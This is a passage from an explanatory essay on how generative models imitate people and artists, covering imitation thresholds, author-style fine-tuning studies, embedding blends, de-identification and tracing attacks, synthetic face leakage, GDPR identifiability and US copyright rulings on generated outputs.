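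The raters' judgements mostly matched the thresholds. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold, for similarity to real photographs. Their judgements of whether the model had imitated the celebrity matched the threshold for 82.5% of the names. For styles, the match was 95%, but that figure comes from one art expert's judgements of 20 artists' styles. Both tasks were also easier than recognising someone unprompted, because the raters had real photographs for comparison or knew which artist to look for.

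The thresholds mark where resemblance begins to rise, which may be well before the likeness is convincing. Even the most photographed celebrities reached an average score of only about 0.5, barely above the 0.46 cutoff used in the study to count two faces as the same person.

Some people's scores did not match their image counts. The actor Thandiwe Newton had 172 images, well below the celebrity threshold, but scored 0.26, while people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. She was previously credited as Thandie Newton, and that spelling added 12,177 images. Most of the other celebrities the model imitated surprisingly well also had a second name. The model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 images, perhaps because she was alone in only six of them. Politicians with under 1,000 images had about twice as many solo photographs as comparable celebrities, which may explain their lower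 threshold.

The method assumes that every image of a person contributes equally, which the Cobb case contradicts. It also assumes that nothing else affects both the number of images and the score, and that two people with the same number of images would be imitated equally well. The team checked the last assumption by averaging the score differences between people whose counts differed by fewer than ten, and got nearly zero. But positive and negative differences cancel in an average, so the result could be close to zero even if individuals varied greatly, as Newton and her neighbours did.

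Counting by captions misses images whose captions don't name the person. In a random sample of 100,000 training images, the team found 52 of Abraham Lincoln, only one of them captioned with his name. Unless some were false matches, this implies more than a million uncounted images of him. The sample is too small to reveal much about less famous people, because someone with 2,000 uncounted images would be expected to appear in it about 0.09 times. Still, images without a name probably do less to teach a model to connect the name with the person's appearance.

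### Newer models and a handful of photographs

These thresholds describe image generators released in 2022. Nobody can repeat the count for a model whose training data is private, but Alper and colleagues found a way to test for imitation without that data. They generated pictures for the names of 1,269 public figures and for similar invented names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. A model that has learned a person's face tends to draw the same face each time, while for an unfamiliar name it draws a range of plausible faces.

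With SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the test distinguished real names from invented ones 79% of the time, and 90% of the time for the more famous half. Scores were lower for Flux, a newer family of models from another company. For one actress, Casey Wilson, SDXL models scored above 0.37 and Flux models below 0.07. Newer models therefore do not necessarily imitate more people by name. Users have speculated that Flux scored lower because its developers removed names from the captions.

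The test measures fame by visits to Wikipedia pages, so it doesn't give a new threshold. It would let the librarian check a generator for her own face without sending anyone a photograph. However, it can be unreliable for shared names such as Michael Jordan, and Alper and colleagues advise against treating a result for one name as conclusive.

The thresholds apply only to a model's original training. A user who tunes a model on one person needs far fewer pictures. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), which tests defences against such tuning, uses four photographs per person. For artists, *StyleGuard* (2025) found five pictures too few for a good imitation and used ten. Other tools need only one photograph.

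Such tools let anyone with a good photograph of someone imitate them, even if the original training data has no pictures of that person. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) checked whether methods that transfer a face from one or a few photographs work only for people in the training data. Of its 240 test faces, 70 had a similarity of at least 0.5 to someone in that data, and leaving them out changed the methods' face scores by less than 0.02.

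### Imitating a living author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well models could imitate 50 award-winning authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They paid 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to produce excerpts of up to 450 words in an author's style. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same task with identical instructions, 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

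The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to recreate. The resulting excerpts shared little wording with the originals.

The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which was the machine's. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice. The paper reports odds ratios, such as 8.16 for the trained readers' judgements of style after fine-tuning. Because choosing one excerpt means rejecting the other, this is the square of the ordinary odds, which are about 2.86 to 1, or 74%. Converted in this way, the shares of pairs in which readers chose the machine's excerpt were:

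| Machine excerpt | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models and none of those written by humans. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for a writer to produce a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable book. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning reversed experts' preference for human writing.

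Models trained on more of an author's text did not produce better imitations. The amount of text may still matter, because every model trained on an author's complete works, and all 30 authors may already have written enough that more would not help.

The study is strong evidence that a model can produce a closer imitation than a trained writer can. It is weaker evidence that readers recognise the imitated author, because they had the original in front of them and had to choose one of two excerpts. If both had been poor imitations, readers would still have had to pick one. The general readers also agreed only slightly with one another. A test of recognition would show readers an excerpt without an author's name and ask which of several novelists wrote it.

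### Why removal can change nothing when imitation works

A few hundred images are enough for a generator to imitate someone by name, yet Dai and Gifford found that removing everything by one artist often leaves a picture almost unchanged. Both can be true of the same generator because the studies measure different things. Write G(p, z) for the picture that a model generates from prompt p and random noise z:

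resemblance = average over z of similarity( G(name, z), the person's images )

change = distance( G(p, z), G₋ᵢ(p, z) )

G₋ᵢ is the model without person i's images. The imitation study always puts the person's name in the prompt, varies the noise and measures how closely the output resembles that person. The removal study keeps the prompt and noise fixed and measures how much the output changes without person i's images. It can also use prompts that don't name anyone.

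Suppose a training set contains 400 paintings of foggy harbours by a painter named Ines, with her name in the captions, and 50,000 by other painters. A user who asks for "a foggy harbour" gets much the same picture whether or not the set includes her work. If the user adds "by Ines" to the prompt, the model produces an imitation of her work, which would probably disappear if the developer trained the model without her paintings.

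The studies also differ in how many images they include per person. Each person or artist in the removal experiments had far fewer images than the lowest imitation threshold of 112, though a smaller generator may need fewer to imitate someone. We can therefore learn little from those experiments about someone with 400 images, and less about a celebrity with 10,000.

The closest thing to the missing experiment happened by accident. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could imitate the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, while version 2.1 could not. They later learned of a report that the developers had excluded his work from the newer model's training data. If so, removing one artist's work did remove the imitation. But version 2.1 also uses a different component to interpret prompts, which Verma and colleagues think is why it generally needs more training images to imitate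 someone. The model may therefore have lost the connection between Rutkowski's name and his pictures, whether or not the pictures were removed from its training data.

A model can still imitate a named artist after the artist's work is removed from the training set if parodies of that work remain, as in the Hockney example. The essay *Style-Aware Generative Models* discusses the same problem with the *Mona Lisa*. It argues that people who ask about credit want to know what the model would be like if Leonardo had never painted the picture. The removal test doesn't answer that question, because without the painting the parodies would not exist either.

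The choice of prompt could matter in a dispute. Dai told Yavuz that a company could remove a copyrighted image and show that the output stays the same. If the company used the prompt "a foggy harbour" for that demonstration, the result would not be relevant to a complaint from Ines about pictures users had requested by her name.

Resemblance alone doesn't establish where a likeness came from. In the MIT article, the law professor James Grimmelmann points out that working attribution would let us tell whether a similarity is due to copying or coincidence, but he expects attribution to fail for the models that matter. A face-verification score can't distinguish copying from coincidence, because the librarian's accidental double on the leaflet could score as high as a portrait generated from her own photographs.

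## Whether averaging over many people hides each of them

Combining many people in one output sometimes makes each of them unidentifiable, but the number of people is a poor guide to when this happens. A company that receives a complaint about a generated face or voice may reply that its model learned from millions of people, and that the output is therefore an average in which nobody can be identified.

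### Galton's composite portraits

In the 1870s the English scientist Francis Galton tried to find the typical face of a group by combining photographs of its members. *Composite Portraits* (1879) describes how he hung the photographs one in front of another so that the eyes lined up, then exposed a single photographic plate to each in turn. If one portrait needed an 80-second exposure, each of eight got ten seconds. Lines that most of the faces shared came out sharp and dark, while individual peculiarities left almost no trace. Galton wrote that the result represented "no man in particular", although anyone glancing at it would take it for a real person.

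One of Galton's own examples suggests that averaging does not always hide each person. He thought that a composite of three portraits resembled all three people equally, but when an engraver copied it onto wood for printing, the copy looked exactly like one of them, whom the engraver had never seen. Galton took this as striking proof that the composite was a true combination. It also shows that a blend of three can contain enough of one person for a stranger to draw that person from it, though Galton was the only judge of the resemblance.

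Psychologists returned to averaged faces around 1990 and found that people tend to rate them as attractive. People also tend to find them familiar, which is a reason to be careful with vague reports that a generated face looks like someone.

Modern generators do not overlay photographs as Galton did. But developers compare faces using embeddings, and one can calculate exactly how much of each person remains when embeddings are averaged.

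### What an average of embeddings keeps

Suppose n people look nothing alike, so the similarity between any two of their embeddings is 0, and each embedding has length 1. Their mean is

m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The dot product of m with any one person's embedding is 1/n, because the other people's embeddings add nothing to it. The length of m is 1/√n. Dividing the first number by the second gives the cosine similarity between the blend and each contributor:

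similarity(m, eⱼ) = (1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

| People in the blend | Similarity to each of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

If a face-verification program has a cut-off of 0.4, a blend of up to six people matches every one of them, but adding a seventh leaves it matching none. At the cut-off of 0.46 that Verma and colleagues used, the limit is four people.

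People rarely contribute equally, however. If person i has weight wᵢ, the similarity becomes

similarity(m, eⱼ) = wⱼ / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If one person has a weight of 50% in a blend and fifty others have 1% each, the blend's similarity to the main contributor is 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.005), or 0.99, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.02. A face-verification program would treat the blend as a portrait of the main contributor.

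Whether a blend hides each person depends on how concentrated the weights are, not on how many people are in it. One person can dominate with much less than half the weight. In a blend of 1,000 people, someone with 5% of the weight has a similarity of 0.86 if the others share the rest equally, and 1.4% is enough to reach the cut-off of 0.4. A blend of only two people can still hide one of them. With weights of 70% and 30%, the similarities are 0.92 and 0.39, so the second person falls just below the cut-off.

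Real people also resemble one another to some degree. If every pair in the blend has similarity ρ and the weights are equal, the similarity to each contributor is

√( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

which never falls below √ρ. With ρ = 0.2, a blend of 100 people has a similarity of 0.46 to each of them, and even a blend of a million stays at about 0.45. Adding more people of the same type will therefore never bring the score below 0.4. But someone who was not in the blend and resembles its members just as much would score 0.44 against the blend of 100. The blend looks like all of these people, and the score is almost no help in working out which of them contributed.

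The same arithmetic works for the voice embeddings used in speaker verification, although the cut-offs differ. A company that defends a synthetic voice as a "universal male voice" would need to show that no single speaker had a large weight, and it cannot show that by counting the speakers in the training data.

This is a simplified model of a generator. Nobody can determine a person's weight from a finished image, and the embedding of a generated face need not be a mean of real people's embeddings. Two older uses of blended faces provide more direct evidence.

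### One face for two people, and one face for ten

A face morph is a picture that blends two people so that a recognition program accepts it as a match for either one. If an applicant gets a morph into a passport or identity card, both people can use the document. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2014. *Arc2Morph* (2026) makes morphs with Arc2Face, a model that generates a face from an identity embedding. They deceived recognition systems about as well as morphs made by the older method of aligning and merging facial landmarks, and sometimes better. The calculation for two people with equal weights predicts that such morphs can succeed.

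Blending can also protect people, if it is done to a whole collection of faces. *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (Newton, Sweeney and Malin, 2003) describes a method, k-Same, that lets organisations share surveillance footage without exposing the people in it. The method picks a face, averages it with the k − 1 faces most like it, and replaces all k originals with copies of the average. It then repeats the process with the remaining faces. With 200 faces and k = 10, the published collection contains 20 different pictures, each appearing ten times.

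Newton and colleagues proved that no recognition software, existing or future, can link a published picture to the right original with a probability above 1/k. Because the ten copies are identical, even a program that had correctly identified the ten people behind a picture could only guess which of them a particular copy had replaced.

The guarantee comes from ambiguity, and the result may still resemble everyone in the average because the method averages people who already look alike. If embeddings behaved as in the formula above, an average of ten people with a similarity of 0.3 to one another would score 0.61 against each of them. A viewer could say with some confidence that the picture came from one of those ten people, but not which one.

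The proof also requires each person to appear in the collection only once. Gross and Sweeney, in *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, tested k-Same on photographs of 203 people with three facial expressions each, and recognition rates stayed well above 1/k. The faces most like a given photograph are often other photographs of the same person, so a group of three faces may be one woman smiling, squinting and looking surprised, and their average is a portrait of her.

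Gross and Sweeney also point out that k-Same works only on a fixed collection. A street camera records people who are not in any such collection, so there is no set of faces to group them with. A generator's training set has both problems, because it may include thousands of photographs of one person and nobody has sorted it into groups of equal size.

Simple blurring gives even weaker protection. People may not recognize a coarsely pixelated face, but software can identify the person by detecting the level of pixelation, applying the same pixelation to a set of known faces and finding the closest match. The public may therefore think a picture is anonymous when an analyst who already has photographs of the candidates can identify the person in it.

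### Finding one person in a pool

The gap between the two observers is widest in genetics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that an individual can be found in pooled DNA data. Researchers had assumed this was impossible, and many studies of disease had published only averages across their participants, partly to protect them.

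Their method uses SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each one a person carries two copies, so the share of copies with version A is 0, 0.5 or 1. The analyst needs the person's own DNA profile (Y), the shares of version A in the mixture (M) and the shares in a reference population of similar ancestry (Pop). For each position, the analyst calculates

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

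If the person is in the mixture, the mixture should be slightly closer to her than the reference population is, so D should be slightly positive on average. Suppose 30% of copies in the population are version A, and both of hers are. If she supplied 1% of the DNA in the mixture, the expected share of version A in the mixture is 30.7% instead of 30%, so D is 0.007.

Random variation hides a difference that small at any one position, but averaging over many positions can reveal it. If D averages 0.004 and typically varies by 0.05 from one position to the next, its average over 100 positions is only 0.8 standard errors above zero. Over 10,000 positions it is 8 standard errors above zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

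Homer and colleagues tested whether they could detect individuals in DNA mixtures of known people, ranging from two contributors to more than 200. In the mixtures with more than 40 people, they identified every contributor they tested and wrongly flagged nobody, even when each person supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, the method also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an analyst with a mother's DNA could detect her son in the mixture.

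Someone who already has a person's DNA profile could use a study's published averages to learn that the person took part, even though nobody could recognise anyone by looking at the averages. If the averages describe patients with a particular disease, this also reveals the person's diagnosis.

Statisticians call methods of this kind tracing attacks, and Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out how well the best possible one performs against each individual. An analyst sees the average of n people's data, knows the population well and must decide whether one particular person was included. The answer depends on a leakage score:

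score = (1/n) × Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

Here zⱼ is the person's value on trait j, and μⱼ and σⱼ² are the trait's population mean and variance. The sum measures how unusual the person is across all traits. If inclusion and exclusion are equally likely beforehand, the analyst is right with probability Φ(√score / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that the traits are independent and that both the number of traits and the number of people are large.

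In their simulation, the published average covers 1,000 people and 5,000 yes-or-no traits. A typical person's score is about 5,000/1,000, or 5. The formula gives these success rates:

| Person's squared distance from the norm | Leakage score | Analyst is right |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the typical value | 1.25 | 71% |
| Typical | 5 | 87% |
| Four times the typical value | 20 | 99% |

With only 50 traits, the typical score would be 0.05 and the analyst would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An average therefore hides a typical person well when it covers many people and few traits.

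The embedding calculation gives the same ratio. The average of 100 unrelated faces has a similarity of 0.10 to each contributor, far too low for anyone to see a resemblance. Strangers' scores scatter around zero with a typical spread of 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the embedding. With 512 entries, a common size for faces, the spread is 0.044, so a contributor's score is more than twice the typical spread. An analyst who has both the average and a contributor's photograph therefore has some evidence that the contributor was included.

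Adding random noise to each person's data weakens the attack. Noise with the same variance as the natural differences between people halves the leakage score and reduces the analyst's success against a typical person from 87% to 79%. Averaging only a random half of the people also halves the score. Differential privacy puts a formal limit on what such an analyst can learn.

An analyst who studies a generator usually has the model or its outputs, not an average of its training data, so these percentages don't apply directly. The attacks still work in some cases, as Carlini and colleagues showed with small image generators. The attacks' success rates may also understate the risk. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that an attacker sometimes needs many more reference examples than the model had training examples, and that current attacks can't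 make use of that many.

### Generated faces that match real people

Developers of face-recognition programs increasingly train them on generated faces to avoid collecting photographs of real people without their consent. This protects privacy only if the generated faces don't belong to the people whose photographs trained the generator.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared six collections of generated faces with the real photographs used to train their generators. They examined the 1,500 closest pairs for each collection and found convincing matches in all six, including one whose makers had tried to remove faces too similar to the training data. Some pairs were nearly the same picture, while others seemed to show the same person in a different pose or light.

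They also report that, for almost every generated face, a recognition program would accept some training photograph as the same person, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 10,000. But large collections produce many false matches. At that error rate, even a face that copied nobody would match about 49 of the 494,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace, one of the training collections. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warn that the scores alone do not prove a leak. They set aside pictures of children, who are hard for both software and people to tell apart, and accepted an example only when several observers agreed.

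Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, tested the usual method by comparing generated faces with photographs that the generator had never used. Every picture in SynFace, a generated collection with no connection to CASIA-WebFace, had a match in CASIA-WebFace. Results also varied with the matching program. For one pair of collections, one program found matches for 0.3% of the generated faces and another for 97.4%, although both had cut-offs meant to accept one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

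Their alternative takes account of how much real people resemble one another. For each generated face, they find the most similar real person. For each real face, they find the most similar *other* real person. They average the similarity scores of five recognition programs and calculate

scaled overlap = 100 × Pr( a generated face's best score is higher than a real face's best score )

A value of 50 means that generated faces are no closer to real people than real people are to one another. Higher values are evidence of a leak. The researchers calculate it for single pictures, and for people by averaging the embeddings of all the pictures meant to show the same person.

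| Generated collection | Real collection | People | Single pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | 38.8 | 21.3 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Three of the nine collections tested scored above 50 for people. The worst, CemiFace, contains 55 pictures of each supposedly invented person, five of which turned out to be copies of a real photograph. Without those copies the score for people was still about 89, so the other pictures also closely resembled real people. The leak came mainly from a separate set of real faces used to steer the generator towards particular identities. CemiFace scored only 44.4 against the photographs that trained the generator.

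The scores for single pictures were mostly much lower than those for people. A generator can therefore produce new pictures of a real person without copying any photograph, as Stable Diffusion did with Barack Obama.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten real photographs closest to each generated face. These usually showed six to eight different people, and in most collections a single person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the generated faces. By this measure, most generated faces are blends. In SFace2, however, a single person dominated the ten for 6.6% of the faces, or about 69,000 of 1.05 million. These figures measure resemblance, so they do not prove that those people's photographs caused the outputs.

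A low score for a whole collection can also hide a few bad cases. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, named IDiff-Face as one of two collections where leaks were most apparent, yet its scaled overlap is below 50. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes collections, so a low score is little help in judging whether a particular person's face has leaked. They recommend comparing individual pairs for that.

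### Who gets the least protection from a crowd

People with unusual features are easier to trace, because the leakage score rises with the square of their distance from the norm. A singer with a very rare vocal break may be easy to detect in an average of a thousand voices, while one with an ordinary baritone may be hard to detect. Generators pose a second risk to people with unusual features, because any output with a feature few others share is likely to resemble them, and people who know the feature will notice it.

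An output can also draw on far fewer people than contributed to the training set. The retired botanist is one of millions of contributors, but a picture of a liverwort may depend almost entirely on her drawings. If a company cites the total number of contributors, that figure has little bearing on such a request.

Repetition also increases a person's weight in the average. k-Same failed to protect people when a collection had several photographs of each person, and generators are more likely to copy repeated images. Fame causes this repetition, so averaging over many people often protects a celebrity less than it protects a bystander in the same photograph. The bystander may still be exposed if an analyst has another picture of them to compare.

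Naming a person in the prompt changes the weights for that request. Suppose a generator blends a thousand country singers equally when someone asks for "a country song". The output's similarity to each singer would be 0.03. If adding one singer's name raised that singer's weight to 5%, the similarity to that singer would rise to 0.86, with the same training data and the same number of contributors. Actual generators are more complicated, but the imitation threshold shows that a few hundred captioned pictures can be enough for a name to have this kind of effect. CemiFace shows that a face embedding can also do this without a name.

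Attribution decay is little reassurance to someone whose likeness a model generates in this way, because the face can be recognisable even if removing that person's data would not change it.

### When European law treats someone as identifiable

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, which helps interpret the law, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the methods that the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. If no one is identifiable by this test, the information is anonymous and the law does not apply to it.

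The test therefore covers identification by an analyst as well as by the public. A blend that no passer-by would recognise can still be personal data if someone could realistically, and not just in theory, identify a contributor with a face-search engine or a second set of records.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this reasoning to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through prompts, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case whether a model meets this standard.

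The opinion sets no number of people above which a model becomes anonymous, and the evidence on blending suggests that no number would work. Stable Diffusion had a vast training set and still reproduced Ann Graham Lotz's portrait. A developer would do better to show that it had tested the most exposed people, including those whose images were duplicated many times in the training data. The anonymity test concerns people whose data went into the model, so it does not cover the librarian whose face a generator produced by chance. Whether that portrait is information about her is a separate question.

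The EU's highest court has since made clear that the answer can depend on who holds the data. After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The case was about whether the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

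The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), overturned a lower court's decision that had favoured the agency. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary, the court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. Coded data is not always personal data for the recipient, but the duty to inform people applies when the organisation first collects the data. Whether the data is personal for the recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*.

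Suppose a studio averages eight employees' portraits and sends the result to a magazine. The studio has the originals and knows who is in the blend, so it would struggle to argue that the picture is anonymous to the studio itself. The picture may well be anonymous to the magazine, unless the blend is so uneven that a face search finds one of the eight. Similarly, a developer that keeps its training photographs may be able to identify people in outputs that its customers can't link to anyone.

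The European Commission has proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data instead. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

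## Copyright: copied expression and unprotected style

Copyright protects works, whether or not anyone can tell who made them. In the United States, someone who sues for infringement must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work.

Courts ask two questions about copying. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, a ruling in one of the lawsuits against Suno, the federal judge Saylor (2026) gives the usual test, which is that the defendant must have copied the work as a matter of fact and that the copying must have made the two works substantially similar. Lawyers often call the first requirement copying in fact and the second improper appropriation. Copying in fact is a causal question about how the defendant's work came about. A jury can decide improper appropriation, which concerns resemblance, by comparing the two works.

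### Proving that copying happened

Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of copying, such as a witness. They usually rely on access, meaning that the defendant had an opportunity to see or hear the work, together with similarities that copying would explain better than chance. These similarities, called probative similarity, can include features that copyright doesn't protect. For example, a misspelled road name isn't protected, but finding the same misspelling on two street maps is good evidence of copying.

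A plaintiff with no evidence of access can still prove copying in fact if the similarity is striking enough. In *Rucker v. Fasano et al*, a federal court explained that the similarity must practically rule out independent creation, coincidence and a common earlier source.

Courts don't put numbers on this, but a rough calculation shows how access and similarity combine as evidence of copying. Suppose that, before hearing two songs, a judge puts the odds of copying at 1 to 100 if the second songwriter owned the earlier record, and at 1 to 1,000,000 without evidence of access. The songs share a phrase that a copyist would reproduce half the time and an independent songwriter would write by chance once in a thousand songs. The shared phrase multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.001, or 500, which makes them 5 to 1 in favour of copying with access but still 2,000 to 1 against without it. If the shared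 passage were so long that chance would produce it only once in a billion songs, the odds would be 500 to 1 in favour of copying even without access.

### Deciding whether the defendant took too much

A defendant who copied can still win if the copied material was unprotected. Sobel traces the two most influential tests for infringement to federal appeals courts. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a dispute over popular songs, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, allowed experts to analyse the works to help decide whether copying had happened. Experts have no say in whether the copying was wrongful, which depends on whether the defendant took too much of what lay listeners enjoy in the plaintiff's work. Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, quotes a later formula about an ordinary observer who would overlook the differences "unless he set out to detect the disparities".

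In *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, adopted a two-part test. The extrinsic test compares features one can list, such as a film's plot, dialogue and characters, and may use experts. The intrinsic test depends on how an ordinary reasonable person responds, without experts or a list.

Judges therefore have to separate a picture into its elements and also respond to it as a whole, and Sobel finds that several admit they struggle to do the first. In one case, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that the line between an idea and its expression is meaningless for photographs, since an artist's idea may be to show a particular subject in a particular way.

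Because copying in fact and substantial similarity are separate questions, there are four possible combinations:

| | Protected expression is similar | Protected expression is not similar |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant copied the work | A model prints a chapter of *Harry Potter*: infringement, unless a defence such as fair use applies | A model that learned from the botanist draws a new liverwort with her dotted shading: probably no infringement |
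| Defendant did not copy it | Two strangers take the same photograph of a lighthouse from the same rock: no infringement | No claim |

A court can decide a copyright claim without settling whether the defendant copied the plaintiff's work, as one did in a dispute between two novelists. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), Lynne Freeman had sent her literary agent at least 10 to 15 drafts and copies of notes for a novel, and the same agent represented Tracy Wolff, who wrote the *Crave* series. The court assumed access and probative similarity for the sake of argument, considered only substantial similarity, and ruled against Freeman, who has appealed.

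Strong proof of access can't make up for weak resemblance. The Ninth Circuit used to require less similarity when access was easy to prove, but it dropped that rule in 2020. A painter who finds her work in a training set has strong evidence of copying in fact, but she still has to show that an output copies her protected expression.

### When style counts as expression

American copyright law doesn't protect ideas, procedures, processes or systems, and judges usually treat style as one of these. In its 2024 report on digital replicas, which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance, the US Copyright Office also wrote that copyright doesn't protect artistic style as a separate element of a work. It advised Congress not to include style in a law on replicas.

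*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) is the leading case in which copying a style counted toward infringement. Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover of the world as a self-centred Manhattan resident sees it, with the city large in the foreground, the rest of the United States as a dull beige rectangle and three foreign countries as blips on the horizon. Columbia's film poster showed Manhattan from the other side, with different landmarks. The judge still ruled for Steinberg without a trial, writing that style is "one ingredient of 'expression'". The similarities he listed included the vantage point, the sparse detail of distant objects, the handwritten lettering and the rendering of the horizon.

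The painter Maya Hayuk lost a similar argument in *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016). Hayuk paints arrangements of brightly coloured triangles, quadrilaterals and circles, and a Starbucks campaign used similar ones. She claimed that Starbucks had taken the overall concept and feel of several paintings. The judge dismissed the complaint because Hayuk had to show substantial similarity to a particular painting and had not, and suggested that she was claiming to own a style.

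Sobel argues that "you can't copyright style" is a poor summary of these cases. He defines style as the cumulative effect of many expressive choices, and courts agree that a combination of elements can be protected even when no single element is. Judges tend to call such a combination expression when they protect it and style when they don't, so the slogan is close to circular. Sobel is describing what courts do and doesn't argue that they should protect more. If he is right, outcomes are hard to predict, which is bad for an illustrator deciding whether to sue.

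The botanist's position looks weak even on this account. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), an artist sold the copyright in a painting of a cardinal and later painted another cardinal much like it. The Third Circuit found no infringement because realistic pictures of nature have only weak protection, since the bird itself limits the painter's choices. The court suggested that a Monet would be easier to protect. Sobel thinks the judges mistook conventions for reality, since no living cardinal is shadowless and motionless against a white background. Still, under the ruling, a scientific drawing of a liverwort would probably get less protection than a foggy harbour by Ines.

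Generators raise the single-work problem that defeated Hayuk's claim. Their imitations, such as those from the model tuned on Hollie Mengert's drawings, may resemble everything an artist made without being close to any one picture. Sobel points out that the single-work rule has a large exception for fictional characters. In 1995 a California court stopped a Honda advertisement with a suave, James Bond-like hero. The court protected the character for traits developed over sixteen films, without finding that the advertisement copied any single film. No federal appeals court has refused, in a binding ruling, to consider a visual artist's style across several works.

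A novelist may therefore have a stronger copyright claim than a painter, for example over the scene GPT-4.1 wrote using George R. R. Martin's characters.

### What courts have decided about generated outputs

Most American rulings on generated outputs decide only whether a lawsuit can continue. At that stage, judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so a ruling for the plaintiff is not a finding that the model copied anything.

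In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the case over the "collage tool", the artists argued in 2023 that every output infringed their copyrights, so they didn't need to show any resemblance. The judge rejected this but let them amend their complaint. The new version cited comments by Stability's chief executive, academic papers on models that reproduce training images, and pictures that users could get by prompting with the artists' names. Those pictures mimicked aspects of the artists' work without infringing it. In 2024 the judge allowed the claim to proceed and left the strength of the evidence for summary judgment, a later stage when a judge can decide the case without a trial.

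Saylor relied on that decision in August 2026, in *Justice v. Suno*, a separate case from Jason Isbell's. Tony Justice, an independent country musician, and his companies say that Suno downloaded their songs from YouTube and now generates music that copies them. The complaint lists about 100 outputs that replicate or closely resemble other people's songs, but none that resembles a Justice song. It also cites comments by Suno's chief executive that the model can replicate real artists' vocals and songs.

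Suno argued that the plaintiffs had to identify the infringing outputs, especially since anyone can use its service to look for them. Saylor held that they did not have to at this stage, and that it was plausible that Suno had also produced outputs similar to their songs. Whether the plaintiffs can find any is a question for after discovery, the stage when the parties must hand over evidence.

Another federal judge reached the opposite result in Justice's suit against Udio, a rival music generator. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed the output claim in May 2026 because the complaint lacked specific allegations, and gave the plaintiffs 30 days to add some.

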